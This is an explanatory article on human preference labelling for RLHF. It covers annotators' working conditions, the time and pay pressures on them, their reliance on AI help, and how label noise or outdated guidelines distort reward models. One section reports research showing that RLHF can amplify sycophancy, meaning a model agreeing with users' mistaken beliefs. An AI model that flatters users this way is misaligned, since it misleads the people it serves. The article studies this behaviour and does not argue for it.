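The most detailed survey is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questionnaire on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 companies, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and earned a median of $15 an hour. Their jobs ranged from rating search results to writing content, so only some of them produced preference labels.

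| Subject | What respondents said |
|---|---|
| Training | Highly effective 15%, moderately effective 49%, not effective 36% |
| Tasks without adequate training | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least monthly 37%, never 13% |
| Metrics for staying in good standing | Completely clear 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| Estimated time per task | 69% have to meet one, and more than half of these say it is often too short for accurate work |
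| Skipping or escalating tasks for lack of time | More than 60% at least once in a while, 33% frequently every week |

According to the report's summary, 87% of respondents regularly get tasks without adequate training. That figure appears to include everyone who didn't answer "never", even people who get such tasks once a month. The 46% who get them at least several times a week are a better measure of how many people regularly have this problem.

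Several respondents described instructions that changed or were incomplete. A fact-checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions "back to back to back" and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the company expected 97% accuracy, although its documents didn't cover the range of AI responses people had to rate. If "accuracy" meant matching a reviewer's preferences, few honest annotators could reach 97%, because people often disagree about preferences.

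AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe a change in Google's policy for specialised content. Google had encouraged annotators to pass a response to someone else if they lacked the expertise to judge it. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An annotator who can't follow the chemistry in an answer might now rate it on grammar and tone instead of passing it on, so the new policy may produce systematic noise in favour of fluent answers.

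### How scoring changes a guess

When a reviewer marks a label wrong and names the rule it breaks, the annotator can apply that rule next time. If she sees only a score, she has to guess the reason. She might notice that her score falls after she has chosen several short answers, and start choosing longer ones whenever she is unsure. If her reviewers happen to like long answers, her score will go up, but she will have learned their taste rather than the guidelines.

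Scoring annotators by agreement with their colleagues creates a related problem, because it rewards them for predicting other people's labels instead of reporting their own judgment. Suppose Ana is 70% sure the shorter answer is better but expects 60% of her colleagues to choose the longer one. If her job depends on matching them, it is in her interest to choose the longer answer. When all the annotators reason this way, they can mostly agree on an answer that few of them think is better.

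AWU-CWA and TechEquity's interviews suggest that workers often get no explanation of how their work was judged. One person who had worked on several platforms said you can do work "and not know why it's rejected". A business expert who had worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier objected that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. The expert said that managers often told people to raise their average by submitting more good work, because appeals took too much labour.

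Annotators can lose income because of a low score. In the survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them at some point, and 88% of those received no pay during the suspension. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, reports a similar complaint from Kenya. Kings Korodi, who co-founded an organisation for technology workers, said that productivity metrics and accuracy scores directly affect people's income and whether they keep their jobs. Meta and its contractor Sama, where the article's main interviewee worked, didn't respond to requests for comment.

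Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality*, which draws partly on research in call centres, reports that workers could put feedback in context and adopt the suggestions that made sense when managers used it for coaching. When managers used it to evaluate performance, the context often disappeared and the results became more arbitrary. A developer could keep coaching separate from evaluation by explaining errors in ordinary labels to annotators and basing pay only on gold items whose answers are settled.

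### Time limits and pay

Annotators need the most time on the pairs that are hardest to judge. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read preference pairs. The researchers recruited 300 people online to label 1,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people per pair. The text stayed blurred until the annotator moved a mouse over it, so the researchers could estimate which words each person read and for how long.

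Annotators who disagreed read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. That is about six seconds more for two responses of average length. They also went back and forth between the responses more often. The study can't establish causation, but the most natural explanation is that difficult pairs both slow annotators down and lead them to disagree. If so, a fixed time limit would leave annotators too little time on the pairs that need the most thought.

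People also skipped more words towards the ends of responses, especially in the response they rejected. They read almost the same share of words whether they agreed (58%) or disagreed (57%), so de Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But two annotators who both skip the last paragraph can agree while missing the same error in it. The researchers acknowledge that people may overlook relevant information, and suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of responses.

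Pay rules can make a time limit much stricter. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that someone who spends ten minutes on a video with a five-minute estimate gets paid for only five. At $15 an hour, that task pays $1.25, so taking ten minutes cuts the hourly wage to $7.50. A former Outlier worker said that on some projects, tasks expired after a maximum time and paid nothing. Under these rules, annotators lose money by stopping to check a fact or ask a question, and they can avoid that loss by guessing, unless someone catches the guess.

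Skipping hard tasks is less safe than it looks because it changes who labels them. If careful annotators skip long technical pairs because they can't finish in time, those pairs go to people who are willing to guess.

In 2026 reporting by bianet, Victoria said that the client sharply cut the time for each task during the project and withheld pay for work that ran over. Meanwhile, the project's workforce tripled. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but found only three hours of work in her last two weeks because others claimed the tasks within seconds. The time cuts and the expansion could worsen each other's effects, because newcomers, who have the most questions, have the least time to ask them.

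凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese version of a feature that Josh Dzieza wrote for The Verge and New York Magazine after interviewing more than 30 workers. Almost all of them said that requirements grew as projects went on, while time limits and pay shrank. One retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours per task to five, then three and a half. Her task was to write requests that a model couldn't fulfil, which takes far longer than labelling a preference pair.

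A screenwriter called Chris in the article switched off his time-tracking software while he read instructions, to appear faster. This makes recorded times too short. A manager who uses them to set the next time limit will set it too low, and annotators will have more reason to hide their time.

Some reductions are reasonable, because people speed up with practice. But the long-term image checkers cut their time per item by only about 25%, while a drop from eight hours to three and a half is a 56% cut, on a harder task. Paying more may not make up for confusion, since the bonus in the building-entrance experiment clearly helped only people who had the full rules.

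Unpaid preparation also affects labels. In the survey, 26% of respondents said they weren't paid for training time, and 53% said they weren't paid for qualification tests. A WeLocalize worker said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it to avoid paying for it. If reading a new guideline version takes half an hour, an annotator on $15 an hour loses $7.50 in earnings by reading it, so some will probably skim it.

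### What the accounts can and can't establish

These accounts come from people who chose to answer a survey or speak to a journalist. People with grievances have more reason to do so, but confidentiality agreements and fear of dismissal keep some critics silent. Several accounts involve the same few companies and could describe the same projects. The accounts show that unclear instructions and unanswered questions occur in this work, but not how common they are across the industry. It is also unknown how much label noise these problems cause, because nobody compared the workers' labels with correct ones.

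In Dzieza's feature, the companies defend monitoring software as necessary for recording hours accurately and preventing workers from using AI to cheat. That may be true, but accurate records don't show whether workers have enough time to read two long answers properly.

A developer could test whether a shorter time limit increases errors by randomly giving half its annotators five minutes per pair and the other half ten, then comparing their errors on the same gold items. To detect a rise in errors from 10% to 15%, each group would need to label about 700 gold items in total, spread over many people. The same design could compare tracked questions with a chat channel, as long as the two groups couldn't read each other's answers.

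### Hidden use of AI and deliberate bad labels

An annotator under pressure can ask a chatbot to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said companies had fired people for using AI, and one of the two said they saw colleagues using it "all the time". Another contractor, who had used AI and lost the job, said they "just needed a little boost".

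Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It added that it invests heavily in detection and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. Companies like Mercor sell human judgment, so a label secretly made by a chatbot isn't what the customer paid for. A model trained on that label can also learn the chatbot's mistakes.

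Reviewers look for signs of AI use such as repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. According to an internal document, they should judge the overall pattern and not use AI detectors, which it describes as unreliable. These signs work better for written comments than for preference labels, because a click on "A" contains no wording or punctuation to examine. Speed is also ambiguous evidence when the project keeps cutting the time allowed. The retail specialist in Dzieza's feature turned to chatbots after her limit fell to three and a half hours, and asked one to make her text sound more human.

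The same document instructs reviewers not to tell contractors why they suspect AI use, since that would make it easier to hide. This is a sensible precaution against cheating, but it means a wrongly suspected contractor can't correct a misunderstanding or learn what was wrong with the work.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they felt guilty about the work. They said they either paid no attention and chose "randomly", or deliberately chose the worst response. If this person produced 1% of the labels on a project where everyone else errs 10% of the time, choosing at random would raise total noise to 10.4%. Picking the wrong response 90% of the time would raise it to 10.8%. One such person does little harm, but many would do more. Hidden gold items should catch them, because someone choosing at random gets at least 18 out of 20 right only about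 once in 5,000 attempts.

### Reference material and timely hints

Developers can also help annotators openly. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave annotators notes written by language models about each pair of responses. The notes listed qualities a good response should have and included a short guideline for that pair. Under the full protocol, annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult chat assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves.

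The team tested three levels of help and trained a reward model on the labels from each. Scores are averages over benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better response.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score | Gain over starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Notes about the pair as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
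| Full protocol, with search and AI tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same annotators worked at all three levels but labelled different pairs at each, so that they would not remember their answers. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain from unaided labelling and the 0.7-point advantage of the notes could therefore largely reflect which pairs each set contained. The gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained by differences between the sets, although practice may have contributed if the annotators reached that level last.

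A tool can also give a hint after the annotator has made a choice. LabelAId, a research system from 2024, showed a warning to people marking accessibility problems in street images if it predicted that their label was wrong. A late hint is useful for preference labels because the annotator has already formed an opinion, which the tool can save before showing the warning.

### When annotators copy the model

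Liu and colleagues also used different methods to relabel pairs from their human-verified set and measured how often the new labels matched the originals. They separated pairs with fairly objective answers from more subjective ones.

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
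| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

People and models together score higher in the table than either does alone, but the scores measure consistency with labels made by people who could also consult language models. They can't show how much more accurate the combined methods are. For objective pairs, the team often had a model judge each response correct or incorrect in advance. If the model was wrong and the annotator accepted its verdict, a similar model would later repeat the mistake and count as right, while an unaided person who noticed the error would count as wrong. The team also discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide, so the scores cover the clearer cases.

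Annotators may copy the model, and the developer may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. In the next example, annotators working alone are right 80% of the time, the model is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Never copy | Copy on half the pairs | Always copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single label is right | 80% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 77.5% | 100% |
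| Annotator and model agree | 71% | 85.5% | 100% |
| Majority of three annotators is right | 89.6% | 87.9% | 85% |

Copying the model's label makes each annotator's label slightly more accurate, so a developer who collects only one label per pair benefits. With three labels per pair, the majority label becomes less accurate even as agreement rises, because the annotators increasingly share the model's errors. Annotators who always copy add nothing to what the model alone could provide. Their labels are also useless for evaluating the model, because it would appear to be right every time.

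The form of the help probably matters. Annotators can check test results from running code, but they may accept a statement such as "Response B is better" without checking it. Evidence can also mislead them, since a language model may select what they see.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Xiaohongshu, the company behind the RedNote app, uses when calibrating AI judges of search answers against human labels. One group of annotators scores answers without seeing the judge's reasoning. Another group sees the reasoning and the cited evidence, which helps it find plausible but false claims. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide the case and set the standard for similar ones.

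The experts are needed because the assisted group may differ from the others either because it found an error they missed or because the AI judge misled it. A developer who can't afford two full sets of labels could hide the AI's help on a random tenth of the pairs. In the example above, annotators who copied the model half the time would match it on 85.5% of the pairs where they saw its help, but only 71% of the pairs where the help was hidden. Gold items in both sets of pairs would then show whether the help had made the labels more accurate or only more like the model's.

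## What noisy labels do to the trained model

A reward model learns scores that fit all of its labels together as well as possible, so some labeling errors cancel out and others add up. Random errors mostly shrink the gap between the scores of better and worse responses, while errors that consistently favor one kind of response can make the model score the worse response higher.

### Random errors shrink the score gap

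If a reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula gives a 50% probability that a label favours A when the two responses have equal scores, and 90% when A's score is 2.20 higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities roughly match the share of labels that favour A.

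Suppose careful annotators prefer A with probability p, and each label then flips with probability q. A label favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label didn't flip, or if the annotator preferred B and it did:

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = (1 − 2q)p + q

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, this gives 0.74. The learned gap shrinks from about 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. Given enough data, A scores higher for any q below one half.

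Label noise shrinks the score gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a 60% preference keeps about 60% of its score gap, while a 99% preference keeps only 29% (1.35 instead of 4.60). The reward model still ranks the responses correctly but understates how bad the worst ones are. A response that 99% of people would reject loses by 1.35, not much more than the 1.05 for one that 90% would reject.

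### An old rule can reverse the gap

In the worked example of changed guidelines, 58% of the labels on affected pairs contradicted the current rule, because annotators had labelled most of those pairs before the change. A reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of about 0.32 in favour of the response that the current rule rejects. If everyone had worked under the current rule with the same 10% error rate, the model would have learned a gap of 2.20 in favour of the other response.

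Random noise has to be very heavy to do comparable damage. If 40% of labels flip at random, a 90% preference becomes 58%. The gap is again 0.32, but it favours the better response. Only 13.8% of the labels in the worked example are wrong, yet a model trained on them learns the wrong preference on the pairs that led the developer to change the rule.

Collecting more labels from the same mixture doesn't help. With 100 labels on affected pairs, there is roughly a 5% chance that most of them happen to follow the current rule, and with 800 that chance is practically zero.

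Human labels sometimes have error rates above 50%. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's preferences contradicted the true reward in 60% and 55% of cases in two datasets from a simulated robotics task. People who guessed would be wrong about half the time, so unless the sample was small, the 60% rate suggests that annotators were judging by something other than the reward.

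Systematic errors do much less harm when they leave the preferred response unchanged. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded preferences and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Systematically shifting the grades left accuracy between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels. Making half the labels random lowered accuracy to 0.757. A shift in grades probably changes the strength of a preference more often than its direction.

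### How further training amplifies the error

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how an assistant changes when developers train it against a reward model. In the idealised case, the new probability of a response is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is the optimisation pressure, or how far training may move the assistant from its starting point. The table applies the formula to an assistant that starts by giving each of two responses half the time. It shows how often the assistant gives the response the developer wants.

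| Optimisation pressure β | 20% of labels flipped at random | 58% of labels follow the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 42% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 17% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 4% |

Stronger training compensates when random noise has shrunk a gap, but it makes a reversed gap worse. A small bias in the labels can therefore lead the assistant to give the unwanted response almost every time. The result also depends on how often the assistant gave that response before this training. If it did so only 1% of the time, a β of 5 would raise that to about 5%, not 83%.

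Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for responses that show it than for those that don't, where β is how strongly training favours high scores. When β is small, this amounts to comparing average scores. When β is large, a few unwanted responses with very high scores can make the behaviour more common, even if most unwanted responses score badly.

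To test this, the researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated more candidates and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as predicted. But they tested finished reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias came from annotators' labels.

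*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. In a live test, however, engagement depth (how much people who used the characters engaged with them) fell by 2.9%. On internal prompts, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning.

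Label noise may not have caused the failure of version 12, because reward models make mistakes even without it. In a simulation by Yan and colleagues with eight prompts, eight responses and perfect labels, the reward model still scored some responses wrongly because the comparisons covered too few of the possible pairs.

### Experiments with flipped labels

In 2024, Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random in four public preference datasets and trained four language models on each. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 resulting reward models kept over 90% of their best accuracy. The worst kept 78.9%.

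These percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model scores 70% with the original labels, keeping 90% of that accuracy means scoring 63%, which reduces its advantage over guessing by about a third, from 20 points to 13. Keeping 78.9% would mean scoring about 55%.

Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased, consistent with the formula. The models became less certain long before they started choosing the wrong response. In one case, on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, presumably because the original model was overconfident.

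Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the score gaps directly in reward models of two sizes, trained on about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with up to half the labels flipped. The average gap halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. These results are close to the formula's predictions of about 19% for a 90% preference and about 25% for a near-tie. Accuracy hardly changed at low noise. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably miss the shrinking gap.

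Errors in the test labels also make a loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 65% to 60%. The labels in Wu's test set may be at least that noisy, because people he recruited agreed with only 56.1% of the labels they judged.

Wu also compared flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps and the 30% with the largest. Flipping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal. The smaller model then disagreed with its cleanly trained counterpart on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after he flipped the clearest pairs. The result matters because annotators make most of their mistakes on close pairs. It is also surprising, because reversing a near-tie changes the correct gap very little. It needs repeating before developers rely on it.

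Finally, Wu used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses scored no higher than random ones under the reward model trained on the original labels. The noisy model's own scores for the chosen responses still rose with the number of candidates. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two, even if the scores are random, so a rising reward score is not evidence that the responses are improving.

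Large errors can go unnoticed. Wu recounts that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data months after its release. Showing annotators their own labels again might not catch such a mistake. When Wu secretly showed 50 people responses they had rejected as if they had chosen them, they did not object in 91% of 200 trials.

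### Training on pairs that annotators agree on

If noise does harm, it seems sensible to train only on pairs where annotators agree. The evidence for doing so is mixed.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. Agreement on these comparisons ranged from an even split of 22 votes to all 22 for the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a range of agreement like that of the full dataset, and one selected at random. The reward model trained on the range of agreement was the most accurate on a random test set, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was clearly the least accurate.

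They also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training comparisons | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Range of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
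| Random selection | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the comparisons that annotators agreed on most worked best for factual consistency, but it worked less well for coherence and relevance than training on comparisons from across the range of agreement. This may be because people easily agree when a summary contradicts its source, but find it harder to judge whether it picks out the important points. Filtering for agreement would then remove many of the examples that could teach a model the harder judgment.

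Nie and colleagues ran a more direct test at Meta. Three annotators judged which of two chat responses was more engaging, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the labels. One type of model scored each response separately, and the other compared the two. The table gives accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed.

| Training labels | Scores each response | Compares both |
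|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.84% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.86% | 72.87% |
| All three labels for every pair | 70.59% | 72.08% |
| One random label for every pair | 70.96% | 72.50% |

Removing disagreement from the training labels made almost no difference to the trained model, but removing it from the test set made the measured gains much larger. On a test set with one random label per pair, the model that scores responses separately improved by at most 1.2 points over the starting model, compared with about 4 points on the unanimous set. The model that compares both responses gained 1.5 to 2.4 points, compared with 5.0 to 5.8 on the unanimous set. Nie and colleagues conclude that developers can train on single labels but should test on pairs with several. They caution that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Meta kept only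 labels with high agreement for the task of deciding when a character should generate an image.

#### Why the results differ

Filtering reduces errors but also discards pairs. When a model learns a weak pattern from many pairs, a label with error rate e is worth roughly (1 − 2e)² as much as a correct one. If a developer can afford 3,000 labels and every annotator independently errs 20% of the time, those labels are worth roughly 1,080 correct ones. Filtering them helps only if the labels that remain are worth more than that in total.

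| Use of 3,000 labels | Pairs for training | Wrong labels | Equivalent number of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for each of 3,000 pairs | 3,000 | 20% | 1,080 |
| Three labels for each of 1,000 pairs, majority vote | 1,000 | 10.4% | 627 |
| The same, but only unanimous pairs | 520 | 1.5% | 489 |
| The same, but one label per pair at random | 1,000 | 20% | 360 |

If new pairs are cheap, labelling more of them once, as Stiennon and colleagues chose to do, is better than labelling fewer three times. If the developer already has three labels per pair, training only on unanimous pairs works better than using one random label per pair, but using the majority vote works better than either. Whether a study finds that filtering helps or hurts can therefore depend on what it compares filtering with. With plenty of data, as Meta may have had, the differences could be too small to see.

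The effect of filtering out examples that annotators disagree on depends on why they disagree. If some annotators were careless, filtering removes errors. If the responses are nearly tied, it removes hard examples, and if people have different tastes, it removes evidence of what a minority wants. Filtering doesn't help when annotators share a misreading, because they then agree on the wrong label.

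### Correcting for noise during training

Instead of discarding labels, a developer can change how the model learns from them. If labels flip at a known rate q, the formula for flipped labels also works backwards:

true preference = (observed share − q) / (1 − 2q)

An observed 74% with 20% flips gives back the original 90%. Robust DPO, a method from 2024, builds this correction into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. For each pair, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected training loss as

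[(1 − q) × loss for the recorded label − q × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2q)

On average, this equals the loss that clean labels would give. It fails at q = 0.5, where the labels contain no information.

The correction assumes that every label has the same chance of flipping. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) relaxes this slightly by showing that unequal error rates for the two possible labels are equivalent to a single rate. If annotators err 10% of the time when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, shuffling the order gives an overall error rate of 20%. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that noise also depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

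Correcting all labels with a single flip rate can cause errors in both directions. Suppose 5% of labels flip on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, but the developer assumes a 20% rate for both. After correction, a true 90% preference comes out as only 70% on hard pairs and as 110% on easy ones. A preference above 100% is impossible, so training on the easy pairs would widen the score gap without limit.

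#### Estimating each annotator's reliability

*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates label noise during training and can give each annotator a separate reliability, the probability that their label is correct. The method alternates between estimating how likely each label is to be correct, based on the model's current prediction and the annotator's reliability, and training the model with those estimates as weights. In the second step, it also sets each annotator's reliability to the average of the estimates for their labels.

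For example, suppose the model gives the response that an annotator chose only a 30% chance of being better. If the annotator's reliability is 90%, the label is probably still correct:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 79%

If the annotator's reliability is 60%, the same calculation gives 39%, and training leans towards the opposite label.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, whose training data comes from 227 annotators. They scored the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled score adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

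| Model | Ordinary DPO | With estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 36.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, unadjusted | 39.3 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B, unadjusted | 26.4 | 28.8 |

The gains are consistent, but they don't show that knowing who gave each label caused them. The method also raised length-controlled scores on data without annotator codes, where Cao and colleagues treated all labels as one person's work. DPO's score on that data rose from 40.8 to 44.1 for Llama-3-8B and from 28.5 to 35.5 for Mistral-7B. The Mistral-7B result also depended on the initial reliability, with 90% giving 35.5 and 99%, 75% and 55% all giving about 31.

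On the same data, robust DPO scored 28.1 with Mistral-7B, slightly below ordinary DPO, and 37.3 with Llama-3-8B, well below ordinary DPO. This is some evidence that assuming a single flip rate is too crude, though it comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

#### Why these corrections don't repair old-rule labels

Suppose the developer in the worked example knows the overall error rate of 13.8% exactly and corrects for it. On the affected pairs, the observed 58% in favour of the old rule becomes 61%, and the gap in the wrong direction grows from 0.32 to 0.45. This happens because the correction assumes that the majority is right, but on these pairs the majority is wrong.

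Estimating reliability has the same weakness. On affected pairs, most labels follow the old rule, so the model learns that rule, and labels that follow the current one look like mistakes. An annotator who adopted version 2 promptly could be rated less reliable than one who ignored it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method might fail if it started from a badly misaligned model, because it could then trust incorrect labels too much.

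Yan and colleagues instead leave the labels unchanged and train a reward model that produces several scores for each response, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. The assistant then learns from a combination of the most certain score and the lowest one, which makes it more cautious where the scores disagree. But each score comes from a random share of the same labels. On the affected pairs, the scores would all tend to favour the old rule, so they would disagree too little to make the assistant much more cautious.

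### Using the guideline version in training

A stored version number provides the information these methods lack. Training only on version 2 labels is the simplest way to use it, but in the worked example this would discard 5,520 labels on pairs where both versions favour the same response.

A developer could instead give the reward model the guideline version number as an extra input. During training, the model would receive the prompt, the two responses and the version that the annotator followed. When scoring new responses, the developer would always set the version to 2. None of the experiments described above tests this proposal.

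On the affected pairs, 90% of version 1 labels favour one response and 90% of version 2 labels favour the other. A model that made full use of the version number could learn a gap of 2.20 in the right direction under version 2, while still learning from both sets of labels on all other pairs. The developer wouldn't need to find the affected pairs or pay for new labels.

The method needs enough affected pairs with version 2 labels. The worked example has 320, but it would have none if all the affected pairs had been labelled before the change. The model would then probably apply the old rule under either version number. Wrong version numbers, for instance if some annotators kept using version 1 after the release of version 2, would also make it harder for the model to learn the difference between the versions.

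The guideline version could also be a proxy for other changes, such as a new mix of prompts. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 scored 72.5% on that month's batch of labels for existing conversations, but only 57.5% on the December batch, even though the guidelines had barely changed. A later model trained on all the batches scored 74.2% on both. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their stable guidelines. That is plausible, but they had no comparison in which the guidelines changed.

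To test whether including each label's guideline version number helps a reward model, a developer could train four models on the same pairs. The first would be trained without the version numbers, the second with them, the third with the numbers randomly shuffled, and the fourth on data in which annotators had relabelled the pairs affected by the guideline change. The developer would then compare the models on new pairs of the affected kind, each labelled several times under version 2. If the model with the true version numbers did no better than the one with shuffled numbers, relabelling would remain the safer choice.
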